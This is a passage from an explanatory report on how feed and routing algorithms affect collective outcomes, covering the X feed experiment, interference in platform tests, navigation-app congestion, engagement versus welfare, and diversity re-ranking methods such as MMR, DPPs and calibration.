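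*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a feed can change opinions. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the study, 3,759 of them had used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off separately. The Meta experiment had tested only switching it off.

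| Outcome | Effect of switching on (SD) | Effect of switching off (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

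Switching the algorithm on significantly affected engagement and all three sets of opinions. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on anything in the table, even though about three times as many people took part in that comparison.

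The difference probably comes from the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did (11% of posts against 27%) and more from political activists (27% against 22%). It also favoured conservative posts. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it introduced, so much of its influence remains.

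This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on Facebook and Instagram, since their participants had already used the algorithm before the experiment began. But the two groups in the X experiment also differed. Those on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and were slightly older and more educated. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for personality. The direction of the effect also depends on X's ranking in 2023, and another platform's ranking might favour the left or neither side.

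The Facebook and X results are closer than they first appear. The Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The changes of opinion on X were about that size or smaller, so a similar effect on Facebook could have gone undetected. Neither experiment found a change in affective polarization.

### Well-being

There is less evidence about well-being, and it is mixed. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on life satisfaction. Milli and colleagues found that tweets selected by the ranking made readers angrier (by 0.27 SD), sadder and more anxious, but also happier, again only in the moment. Hiding toxic posts doesn't reliably help either. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that symptoms of anxiety and depression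 rose by 0.15 SD when such posts were hidden from users for six weeks.

### Two readings of the small effects

Some researchers conclude that algorithms matter little compared with what people already want, and that a feed mainly delivers politics its users would have sought out anyway. The Niskanen Center episode suggests that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarization, and Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, wrote that the Meta studies show the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarization. Other findings fit this view. People on X mostly follow accounts that share their values. In the YouTube experiments, liberals and conservatives chose more videos from their own side than chance would predict, whichever recommendations they got.

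Others argue that the experiments can't detect the effects that matter most. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, points out that people who post also learn from a ranking which messages spread, which gradually changes what is available to read. Milli and colleagues make the same point about the chronological-feed experiment, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their study held the supply of videos fixed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, expect a new ranking to have a larger effect if a whole platform adopts it than if scattered volunteers do.

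The evidence supports a narrow version of the first view. Changing an existing user's feed for up to three months has little effect on how they feel about the other party. It is hard to conclude that feeds have no political influence, because the algorithm in the X experiment changed whom people chose to follow. A person's current preferences may partly be the product of earlier recommendations. The gap identified in the argument about supply is real, but the size of the missing effect is unknown, and a null result is not evidence of a large effect elsewhere.

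### Why comparing individual users misses part of the effect

The gap comes from interference, which also complicates tests of navigation apps. For example, a platform that wants to make politics less hostile might give a new ranking to one in a thousand users, chosen at random.

A treated user's feed changes at once, and the experiment records how she responds. Her friends still have the old ranking, so they keep reading and reposting the same things, and what she sees through them stays much the same. Creators still get 99.9% of their audience under the old ranking, so they have little reason to post anything different. The control group draws on the same friends and posts, so subtracting its results from hers leaves only the effect of reordering one person's feed.

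As an invented example, suppose that 20% of all posts are hostile. The old ranking doubles that share, so 40% of each feed is hostile, while the new ranking shows hostile posts in proportion to their share of all posts. Every ten percentage points of hostile posts in a feed add one point to the reader's own hostility. The user with the new ranking sees 20% instead of 40%, so the experiment finds that the new ranking lowers hostility by two points.

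Now the platform gives the new ranking to everyone. Hostile posts stop earning extra attention, so creators write fewer of them, and their share of available posts falls to 10%. Every feed is now 10% hostile instead of 40%. Hostility is three points lower than at the start, and the experiment missed a third of that drop.

Let h(a,b) be a user's hostility when she has ranking a and nearly everybody else has ranking b. The full effect then has two parts:

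h(old,old) − h(new,new) = [h(old,old) − h(new,old)] + [h(new,old) − h(new,new)]

In the example, h(old,old) is 4, h(new,old) is 2 and h(new,new) is 1, so the equation becomes 3 = 2 + 1. The small experiment measures only the first bracket. The second bracket includes all the effects that come through other people, such as friends who become calmer and creators who change what they post.

Adding users doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. The next table assumes that the hostile share of the stock falls in proportion to the number of people with the new ranking.

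| Share of users with the new ranking | Hostile share of the stock | Hostile share of an old feed | Hostile share of a new feed | Measured reduction in hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 15% | 30% | 15% | 1.5 points |
| 99.9% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 1.0 point |

The full effect is three points throughout. As more people get the new ranking, the control group also benefits from the better stock of posts, so the measured difference between the groups shrinks.

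Interference can also make a new ranking look better than it is. If creators found a way around the new ranking and the hostile share of the stock rose to 30%, hostility would fall by only one point across the platform, half the drop measured in the small experiment.

### Experiments that capture more of it

Some study designs can measure part of the missing effect, but they generally need the platform's cooperation. Outside researchers can use a browser extension to reorder one person's feed, but that hardly changes which posts creators are rewarded for.

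A platform can randomise whole communities or regions, for example by giving the new ranking to everyone in a randomly chosen set of cities and keeping the old one in the others. If most friendships are local, most of a user's friends get the new ranking when she does. Local newspapers and politicians also have a reason to adapt to it. National creators don't, because most of their audience still has the old ranking, so the experiment captures only part of the change in the supply of content. Varying the share of users in each city who get the new ranking helps separate its direct effect on a user from the effect that comes through other people.

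The main drawback is lower precision, because the effective sample size is now the number of regions. Suppose the standard deviation (SD) of average opinion across regions is 0.2 times the SD among individuals. With 200 regions, half of them treated, a simple comparison could reliably detect an effect of about 0.08 individual-level SDs. With 20 regions, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.25 SDs or more, twice as large as any change of opinion in the X experiment. Adjusting for opinions measured before the experiment would help, but some platforms may not have enough separate regions to find effects this small.

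To study supply directly, a platform can randomise creators. It applies the new rule to posts from half of them, for all viewers, and compares what the two halves publish over the following months. However, the creators compete for the same places in the feed. If treated creators gain 10% more views and the others lose 10%, the two halves differ by about 20%, although total views haven't changed. Creators may respond to that gap more strongly than they would to a rule that applied to everyone.

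In a long-running holdout, the platform launches the new ranking but keeps a small random group, perhaps 1% of users, on the old one for a year or more. This can reveal slow changes in individuals that a test of a few weeks could miss, such as the gradual shift in followed accounts on X. It doesn't remove interference, because people in the holdout group still read posts from creators who have adapted to the new ranking. In the example above, the holdout group corresponds to the last row of the table, so the comparison would show a reduction of one point instead of three. The platform could also compare the group's hostility with its level before the launch, which was two points higher, but over a real year an election or a war could change opinion just as much.

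## Does a better result for everyone cost the individual user?

A better collective result sometimes leaves individual users worse off, but the loss can be small, and in some cases there is none. Route recommendation is the clearest example, because each user's benefit is easy to measure in minutes and drivers affect each other mainly through congestion.

### Two roads

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou described two roads between the same two places. In a modern version of his example, the first road takes 60 minutes however many people use it. The second takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 60 minutes if everyone does and 30 if half do.

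An app that sends each driver the fastest way will put everyone on the second road, because it is faster than the first until everyone is on it. Everyone then needs 60 minutes. If the app instead sends half the drivers down each road, those on the first need 60 minutes and those on the second need 30, so the average falls to 45 and nobody is worse off. But any driver on the first road could save 30 minutes by ignoring the advice, and if they all do, everyone needs 60 minutes again.

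If x is the share of drivers on the second road, the average time is 60(1 − x) + 60x² minutes, which is lowest when drivers split evenly between the two roads. At that point, a driver on the second road spends 30 minutes travelling, and the tiny delays she causes everyone else on that road add up to another 30. The total of 60 minutes equals the time a trip takes on the first road, where she would delay nobody.

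The price of anarchy is the average travel time when every driver takes the fastest available route, divided by the lowest average a planner could achieve. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proves that it never exceeds 4/3 in any road network where each road's travel time is a fixed amount plus a constant times the traffic on it.

Real roads often break that condition, because delays rise slowly until a road is nearly full and then rise sharply. If the second road took 60 minutes times the fourth power of the share of drivers using it, the best split would put 67% of drivers on it, and their trip would take 12 minutes. The average across all drivers would be about 28 minutes, and the price of anarchy would be about 2.15. The price of anarchy grows without limit as the curve gets steeper.

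### When most drivers follow an app

Navigation apps that give each driver her own best route may work less well as more people follow them. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, tested this by simulating the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They based the trips on GPS records and got routes from real services, including Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. In each run, a set share of drivers followed one service. The others took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to represent imperfect knowledge of the city.

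In light traffic, the services usually reduced carbon emissions, and the reductions grew as adoption rose. That fits Google's simulation of Salt Lake City during the pandemic, which found that travel time fell by 6.5% and emissions by 1.7%.

In heavy traffic, however, emissions in Rome were lowest when 20% of drivers followed Bing Maps, or when 40% followed Google Maps. Beyond those points, the benefit shrank and then reversed, until emissions were as much as 9% higher with Bing Maps, and 2% higher with Google Maps, than if nobody had used an app. In Milan, Google Maps still cut emissions by about a fifth when everybody followed it.

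Cornacchia and colleagues found that in Florence, and for some services in Milan, the environmental benefit peaked at about 60% to 80% adoption and then shrank. In heavy traffic, they report an increase in emissions only for Rome. Their conclusion that the environmental benefits of most services vanish between 60% and 80% adoption is too strong for their Milan results. Pedreschi and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by Cornacchia in which travel times could also rise once adoption passed a threshold.

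The harm depends on which roads the apps favour. At full adoption, drivers used 4% to 14% fewer road segments, because the apps directed them to the same main roads. In Florence, the favoured road had spare capacity, so sending drivers there helped until it filled up, but in Rome the favoured roads were already busy. Cornacchia and colleagues also simulated a plain grid of identical streets. When all drivers had the same start and destination, emissions kept falling as adoption rose, even though the drivers bunched together. When two streams of drivers had to cross in the middle of the grid, the improvement levelled off.

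Giving each driver a greener route didn't solve the problem. TomTom's eco-routing option, which balances travel time against fuel use, followed much the same pattern as the other services. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026), which covers six American cities, notes that one driver's savings are negligible for a city, but widespread adoption changes congestion, so adding up individual savings doesn't give the total effect.

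The simulated apps used typical traffic for the time of day, so unlike real apps, they couldn't redirect drivers as a road filled up. Cornacchia and colleagues think they probably underestimated the effects, because their simulation leaves out the feedback loop between drivers and apps. That isn't certain, since live traffic data might also spread drivers out.

Averages over drivers also leave out people who aren't driving. In Leonia, the New Jersey town that apps flooded with highway traffic, the diverted drivers may well have saved time while making things worse for residents. In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and sent drivers down a single-track country road. Residents of three Perthshire villages couldn't get out, as Loupia (2026) reported in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*.

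### How long a detour is enough?

A planner can get most of the benefit without asking for the largest detours. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (Çolak, Lima and González, 2016) modelled rush hour in Boston, San Francisco, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto, varying how heavily a central routing scheme weighed the social good. Moderate levels were enough to save a significant amount of travel time overall. The detours might add a few minutes to some drivers' trips, according to Physics Today's *Centralized routing scheme could relieve traffic congestion* (2016).

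Pigou's roads show why a moderate weight λ on the collective outcome achieves much of the possible improvement. For each route, the app could add the travel time to λ times the total delay that the driver would cause others, then recommend the route with the lowest sum.

| λ | Share on the second road | Minutes on the second road | Average minutes | Minutes a driver on the first road could save by switching |
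|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60 | 60.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 48 | 50.4 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 40 | 46.7 | 20 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 45.0 | 30 |

A weight of 0.25 already achieves almost two thirds of the possible saving. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 saves only another 1.7 minutes on average, but a driver who ignores the app then gains 30 minutes instead of 20. A company that fears losing drivers to a rival app therefore has good reason to stop well short of the ideal split.

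The company could also cap the detour directly. The app would minimize average travel time but never recommend a route that takes more than, say, 25% longer than the fastest one available. On Pigou's roads, this gives the same result as a λ of 0.25, with 48 minutes on one road and 60 on the other. In a larger network the two rules can differ, because the cap limits how much time any one driver loses and a weight on other people's delay doesn't. The cap is also easier to explain.

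### Google's experiment

Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that apps should deliberately spread drivers over different routes. Madrigal (2018), in *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps*, called this a tough sell because competing companies would have to collaborate. Google has since tried a mild version on its own, in a study Bayen co-authored.

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the experiment, which ran for six months in ten large American cities. In each city, Google chose about 100 congested stretches of road and added a penalty to them when Google Maps compared routes. Drivers who would have used those stretches were sent another way only if it took a similar amount of time, which in effect kept detours short. Fewer than 2% of trips changed. Because one driver's route can affect other drivers' trips, Google switched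 each whole city between the old and new routing from day to day and compared the days.

Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted stretches and by about 0.35% across all the roads whose traffic changed, including those that took the diverted cars. The news site SFGate, which Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) quotes, reported that travel times fell by 0.7% and that speeds rose by about 4.6% in places such as Los Angeles, where Google targeted highways. Google estimates that the change could cut carbon dioxide emissions by thousands of tonnes per city per year. SFGate reported a saving of about 1,000 tonnes a year, about as much as 200 vehicles emit.

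The small gains came from a small intervention. The experiment is good evidence that a company can improve traffic for a whole city while asking very little of any driver. It doesn't show how the gains would grow if Google rerouted 10% or 20% of trips. Bayen warned that if a scheme worked too well, it would attract more cars and cancel its own benefit, an effect called induced demand. The experiment was poorly suited to measuring this, because few people change how they commute from one day to the next.

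### When is there a real sacrifice?

The current design partly determines whether users give anything up for a better collective result. A hypothetical example compares four designs for a navigation app in an area where drivers can take a shortcut through a village.

| Design | Average trip in minutes | Cars per hour through the village |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 900 |
| B | 40 | 600 |
| C | 41 | 300 |
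| D | 45 | 50 |

B, C and D lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. A is not on it, because B and C are each faster for drivers and quieter for the village than A. Switching to C adds a minute to each driver's trip if the company now uses B, but saves a minute if it now uses A. Any claim about how a collective goal affects individual users therefore needs a stated starting point.

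If the current design is already on the frontier, improving the collective result makes some users worse off. If navigation apps had stopped sending traffic through Leonia, residents would have gained and some drivers would have lost a shortcut. A better algorithm might reduce that loss, but somebody would still have to decide how much extra driving time to accept in exchange for clearer streets.

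Some systems can be improved for everyone at once. When the map wrongly showed the A9 as closed, the error hurt both drivers and villagers, so correcting it helped both. Twitter users in the experiment by Milli and colleagues preferred the chronological selection of political tweets, which was less angry, to the ranked one. For political posts, Twitter could perhaps have reduced anger and pleased its users at the same time.

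In other cases everyone can gain, but only if people coordinate. Braess's paradox, which Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968, is an example. In a simple version, two routes lead to work, each made up of a wide road that always takes 60 minutes and a narrow road that takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it. Drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 30 + 60 = 90 minutes. The city then opens a very short link that lets drivers use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. The first person to try it needs only 60 minutes, so others follow. Once everyone uses the link, both narrow roads are full and the trip takes 120 minutes.

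If an app stopped recommending the link and everyone complied, each driver would save 30 minutes. But any one driver could then save another 30 by using the link while the others avoided it. The city can solve this by closing the link, but an app can only hide it, and a rival app can show it again. Pigou's roads pose a similar problem. On any one day, an even split shortens the trip for half the drivers and doesn't change it for the rest. If the app made drivers take turns, they would all average 45 minutes over many trips, but each would be tempted to take the fast road when it was her turn for the slow one.

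Recommending new restaurants can work the same way. Everyone benefits when some diners try an unknown place and report how they liked it, but each diner would rather someone else risked a bad meal.

### When more engagement leaves the user worse off

The cost to a user also depends on how one measures her benefit. *Modeling the Travel Time-Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice* (2026) found that the median "healthy" route cut exposure to pollution by about 42% compared with the shortest route, but took about 28% longer. If only time matters, the healthy route is a sacrifice. If health matters too, it may be a gain. (The figures apply to one traveller at a time. Healthy routes tend to use local streets, which would become more polluted if enough drivers switched to them.)

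The usual measure of a feed's benefit is engagement, which is a more doubtful measure than travel time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

Their model gives each person two sets of preferences. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. "System 2" is forward-looking and determines whether the person visits the platform at all. After each item, system 2 favors continuing with probability q. Once it no longer does, the person tries to leave, but with probability p the last item appeals to system 1 and the person automatically goes on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

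A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item is worth v to system 2, and takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. The second lasts for p/(1 − p) items on average, which are worth nothing to system 2 but still cost W each. For anyone who visits at all, the expected number of items T and the expected net benefit S are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

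S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, system 2 stays away from the platform. The next table uses v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and varies only the moreishness.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed per visit | Items system 2 didn't want | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.90 | No visit | – | 0 |

As p rises, visits get longer and less worthwhile, until the person suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a platform can change only moreishness, the value of p that maximises engagement gives the user exactly zero benefit. A company that cut visits from 15 items back to 10 would lose a third of its engagement, while its users would go from no benefit to the largest benefit available.

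The platform in the model can't tell from the length of a visit how much a user benefits. If p is zero and better content raises q from 0.9 to about 0.92, people also view 13 items, but their benefit is 6.5 instead of 2. The platform wants to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it assumes that people want whatever they keep watching.

More compelling items may also be worth more to the user, so impulsive appeal isn't always bad. If v rises steadily from 1.5 to 2.5 as p goes from 0 to 1, the user's benefit peaks at about 9.7, when she views 12 items per visit. Engagement peaks at about 24 items, where the benefit is zero again. In this case, making the content more compelling helps the user until she views 12 items per visit and hurts her after that.

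The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. This is evidence against the idea that every minute of use benefits the user.

Users can try to steer the algorithm toward what they really want, but it takes discipline. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers someone who wants calm music while working, on a service that gains from longer listening. Suppose a lively track keeps her listening for ten songs and a calm one for two. If she always accepts calm tracks, she must turn down lively ones more than 80% of the time for calm music to bring the service more listening than lively music. Other users with different tastes can make this harder, because they influence what the service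 offers by default.

### Does this let designers overrule people?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, an assumption a critic can reject. Someone who spends an hour on cooking videos after work and later says she should have read a book may be expressing guilt or giving the answer she thinks a researcher wants, and the hour may have done her good. If designers can dismiss what people do as impulse, they can describe almost any fall in engagement as an improvement, and they may end up choosing what everyone sees based on their own ideas about how to spend an evening.

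This is a serious objection, and the model doesn't resolve it. If 13 items per visit can mean a benefit of either 2 or 6.5, the length of a visit can't show whether users are being harmed or are happy. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that it is wrong to assume all online content is addictive, and argue that platforms need other data to find out whether their own content is.

Some of that data can come from choices people make when nothing is tempting them. In the model, system 2 decides whether to visit, so a decision to come back tomorrow or delete the account is better evidence of welfare than another ten minutes of scrolling. A platform could also ask people to choose next week's ranking in advance and let them switch back whenever they like. It would have to ask for an active choice, because many people leave default settings alone out of inertia. If most people keep a ranking that leads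 them to spend less time on the platform, it is hard to argue that the designer overruled them, but if most switch back, the designer has reason to think the lost engagement had some value.

Ranking by engagement also reflects a value judgment, because someone at the company decided to put what people do on impulse ahead of what they would choose on reflection.

The dispute about people's true preferences matters only when a designer claims that a change is good for the users themselves. A rule that keeps through traffic out of Leonia is meant to help the residents, so justifying it doesn't require a theory of what drivers really want. It does require a reason why drivers should be made worse off, and drivers can object only if they know that they are. Roepel (2026) notes in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route* that people in Google's experiment could still pick another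 route. But Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the drivers it rerouted, and someone who thinks she is looking at her fastest route has little reason to check the others.

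## How can a ranking be made more diverse, and what does that cost?

Rankers that score each item independently, as X's does, tend to produce repetition. If one live recording of a song scores highly, the other live recordings probably will too, and they fill the list. Designers usually deal with this by re-ranking, which means choosing a list from the highest-scoring candidates based on both their scores and how they compare with one another. A rule that removes repetition from one person's list may not spread attention over more creators, so the choice of rule depends on the goal.

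### Removing repetition

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a rule called maximal marginal relevance for search results and text summaries. It builds the list one item at a time. At each step, it adds the candidate i with the highest value of

w × rel(i) − (1 − w) × max_{j in S} sim(i,j)

Here rel(i) is the item's relevance, S is the set of items already chosen, and sim(i,j) is the similarity of two items. The rule penalises a candidate for its similarity to the closest item in S. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts, and a weight of 1 gives the ordinary ranking.

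Suppose item A is already on the list and two candidates compete for the second place.

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to A | Value at w = 0.7 | Value at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.390 | 0.530 |

C ranks second at a weight of 0.7 and B ranks second at 0.9, with the switch at about 0.76. Choosing C lowers the relevance score of the second item by 0.25. The user may lose less than that, because B's relevance score doesn't account for A. If B is the same news agency report as A in a different newspaper, someone who has read A gets almost nothing from B.

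In a pilot study by Carbonell and Goldstein, four of five students chose the diverse ranking for a search task. The students found the diverse ranking better for getting an overview and the ordinary ranking better for looking closely at related documents. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the right weight depends on the user's task. Carbonell and Goldstein recommended starting a search with a weight of about 0.3 and moving to about 0.7 once the user knows what she is looking for.

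A determinantal point process (DPP) evaluates the whole set of items together. Physicists first used these processes to describe fermions, a class of particles that tend to keep apart. In the version described by Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, each item has a quality q_i and a list of numbers φ_i that represents its content, scaled to length 1. The similarity s_ij of two items is the dot product of their lists. The designer puts all the pairs into a matrix L with entries

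L_ij = q_i q_j s_ij

and the probability of choosing a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that covers it. For two items, this is

L_ii L_jj − L_ij² = q_i² q_j² (1 − s_ij²)

*An Interpretable Determinantal Choice Model for Subset Selection* (2023) describes the subtracted term as a penalty for similar items. If we use relevance as quality in the example above, the pair A and C is about 2.6 times as likely as the pair A and B, whatever A's quality.

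The determinant also has a geometric meaning. If each item is an arrow whose length is its quality and whose direction is its content, the determinant is the squared area between two arrows, or the squared volume that three or more of them span. This lets a DPP detect repetition that maximal marginal relevance would partly miss. Suppose a list already has a romance with content (1, 0) and a comedy with content (0, 1). A romantic comedy at (0.71, 0.71) has a similarity of only 0.71 to each, so maximal marginal relevance gives it a moderate penalty. But it lies in the same plane as the other two and adds no volume at all, so the DPP would never choose all three. (Real content lists have many more entries, and the volume would be small instead of zero.)

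Finding the set with the largest determinant is slow, so large systems usually add one item at a time. *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) made this much faster. In *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) described a DPP on YouTube's homepage. They trained it on examples of what users preferred, because recommendations can seem worse when the system's definition of diversity doesn't match users' own.

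### Reflecting all of a user's interests

Someone who mostly watches romances and sometimes action films may want a list with both, in about those proportions. Neither of the methods above is designed to produce such a list. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) calls a list calibrated if its mix of genres matches the user's past mix.

Steck, a researcher at Netflix, considers a user who has played 70 romances and 30 action films. If a recommender has only those proportions to go on, it is most accurate when it always predicts a romance, which is right 70% of the time. Predicting romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time is right only 58% of the time. Adding data on each film's popularity may not bring any action films into the list. In the MovieLens film ratings, the most popular film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth most popular. Because this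 user is 2.33 times as likely to play a romance as an action film, the tenth most popular romance is still a likelier choice than the most popular action film, and a list of the ten likeliest films contains only romances.

To prevent this, Steck chooses the list I that maximises

(1 − c) × s(I) − c × Σ_g p(g) log( p(g) / q(g) )

where s(I) is the sum of the items' predicted scores, p(g) is genre g's share of the user's history, q(g) is its share of the list, and c is the weight on calibration. The sum over genres is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes match. Steck blends 1% of p into q so that a missing genre gives a large penalty instead of an infinite one. For the 70/30 user, a list of ten romances scores 1.13. Replacing one of them with an action film lowers this to 0.15, and replacing two lowers it to 0.03. Most of the improvement comes from including the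 neglected genre at all.

Steck tested the rule on MovieLens by hiding some of the films people had played and measuring recall, the share of those hidden films that appeared in the list.

| Weight on calibration | Recall, 10 films | Divergence, 10 films | Recall, 50 films | Divergence, 50 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 | 0.464 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
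| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.463 | 0.092 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

With ten films, a calibration weight of 0.5 removes 60% of the divergence and lowers recall by about 5%. A weight of 0.99 lowers recall by more than half. Longer lists have room for minor interests, so calibration lowers their recall much less.

Calibration has a serious weakness in a feedback loop, because the past mix may itself be a product of the recommender. The news app in the earlier example was perfectly calibrated to its user's recent clicks, and one topic still took over her feed. Steck recognises that a calibrated list can keep people in a filter bubble, and suggests replacing the target p(g) with

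β × p₀(g) + (1 − β) × p(g)

where p₀ gives every genre some share, including genres the user has never tried. With two topics, an even p₀ and β at 0.2, this is the safeguard that limited the news app's drift.

Calibration has many other versions. Da Silva and Jannach (2025), in a survey also titled *Calibrated Recommendations*, describe targets that give recent choices more weight, targets that predict a user's future interests, and a system-wide target that experts set and combine with each user's own.

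### Is the best list diverse anyway?

The fall in recall may partly reflect how researchers measure accuracy. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people usually use only a few of the items they see. Someone choosing a film for the evening will watch only one, so a list with ten films she would enjoy equally is no better for her than a list with one of them.

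In this model, a user wants exactly one type of item, which is type t with probability p_t. Items of any other type are worth nothing to her, and items of the right type have random values that the recommender can't see in advance. The recommender picks n items to maximise the expected total value of the best k. If k equals n, the user consumes all the items, so the best list contains those with the highest individual expected values. If k is small, a second item of the same type adds less than the first, because it matters only if it turns out better.

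The effect is easy to calculate for Steck's user if she watches one film and the values of films in the genre she wants follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1.

| Romances and action films on the list | Expected value of all ten | Expected value of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 7.0 | 2.05 |
| 7 and 3 | 5.8 | 2.37 |
| 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 2.28 |

The calibrated list of seven romances and three action films scores 17% lower than the all-romance list if we add up the values of all ten films, but 15% higher if we count only the film she watches. Adding a tenth romance raises the expected value of the best film by 0.07, while adding the first action film raises it by 0.30. Peng and colleagues prove that, with this distribution, the best mix approaches the user's own proportions as the list gets longer.

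How far the argument goes depends partly on the assumption that values follow an exponential distribution. If they are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best long list for this user is about 60% romance. If they follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few films are vastly better than the rest, another romance is always worth trying because it might be one of those few. With a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, for example, the best list is about 84% romance, which is less diverse than a calibrated list.

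Many of the proofs also concern very long lists. Suppose a user wants comedy with probability 0.9 and action with probability 0.1, and each film of the type she wants satisfies her with probability 0.4. The list of a hundred films most likely to include at least one that satisfies her has 52 comedies and 48 action films. The best list of ten has seven comedies and three action films, and the best list of five has only comedies. On a phone screen that shows four or five items, she would therefore see no action films.

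The assumption that each user wants one type at a time matters less than the assumption that she consumes only a few of the recommended items. Peng and colleagues show that, with two types and items that either satisfy or don't, the long-run result is the same if some users want both. The consumption assumption suits a shop or a film service, but someone who lets a playlist run hears most of what the service picked, so k is close to n and the argument largely fails. With evenly spread values and a 70/30 user, the best mix stays about the same until she consumes around 40% of the list.

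The model can also favour unpopular types for reasons unrelated to representing a user's interests. If items of some types are less likely to satisfy someone who wants that type, long lists include more items of those types. Peng and colleagues use this to explain why supermarkets stock more kinds of ice cream than milk, although more shoppers want milk. Almost any milk will satisfy someone who wants milk, but people are particular about ice cream.

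The argument therefore shows that some, but not necessarily all, of the apparent loss from diversity comes from counting items that nobody will use. Tests on past data also give mixed results. In *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022), putting more weight on relevance in one algorithm sometimes raised accuracy and lowered diversity, as expected, but on two shopping datasets both rose or both fell over some ranges of that weight.

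### When everyone gets the same varied list

The methods so far diversify each person's list separately, which does not guarantee collective diversity. Suppose a music service has ten listeners and a hundred songs, ten in each of ten genres. If it recommends the most popular song in each genre to everyone, each list covers all ten genres. But the lists are identical, so ninety songs get no exposure and the Gini coefficient for exposure is 0.9. If the service instead gives each listener all ten songs from a different genre, every song appears once and the Gini coefficient is 0, but each list contains only one genre. The diversity paradox is a less extreme version of the first case.

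To spread exposure, the system has to consider many users' lists together. One way is to limit how often it shows each item. Let x_ui be 1 if user u sees item i and 0 otherwise, and let r(u,i) be the item's relevance to that user. The system maximises

Σ_u Σ_i x_ui r(u,i)

subject to two conditions, that each user sees n items and that each item appears on at most K lists. Suppose three listeners each get one recommendation.

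| Listener | Hit song | Song X | Song Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

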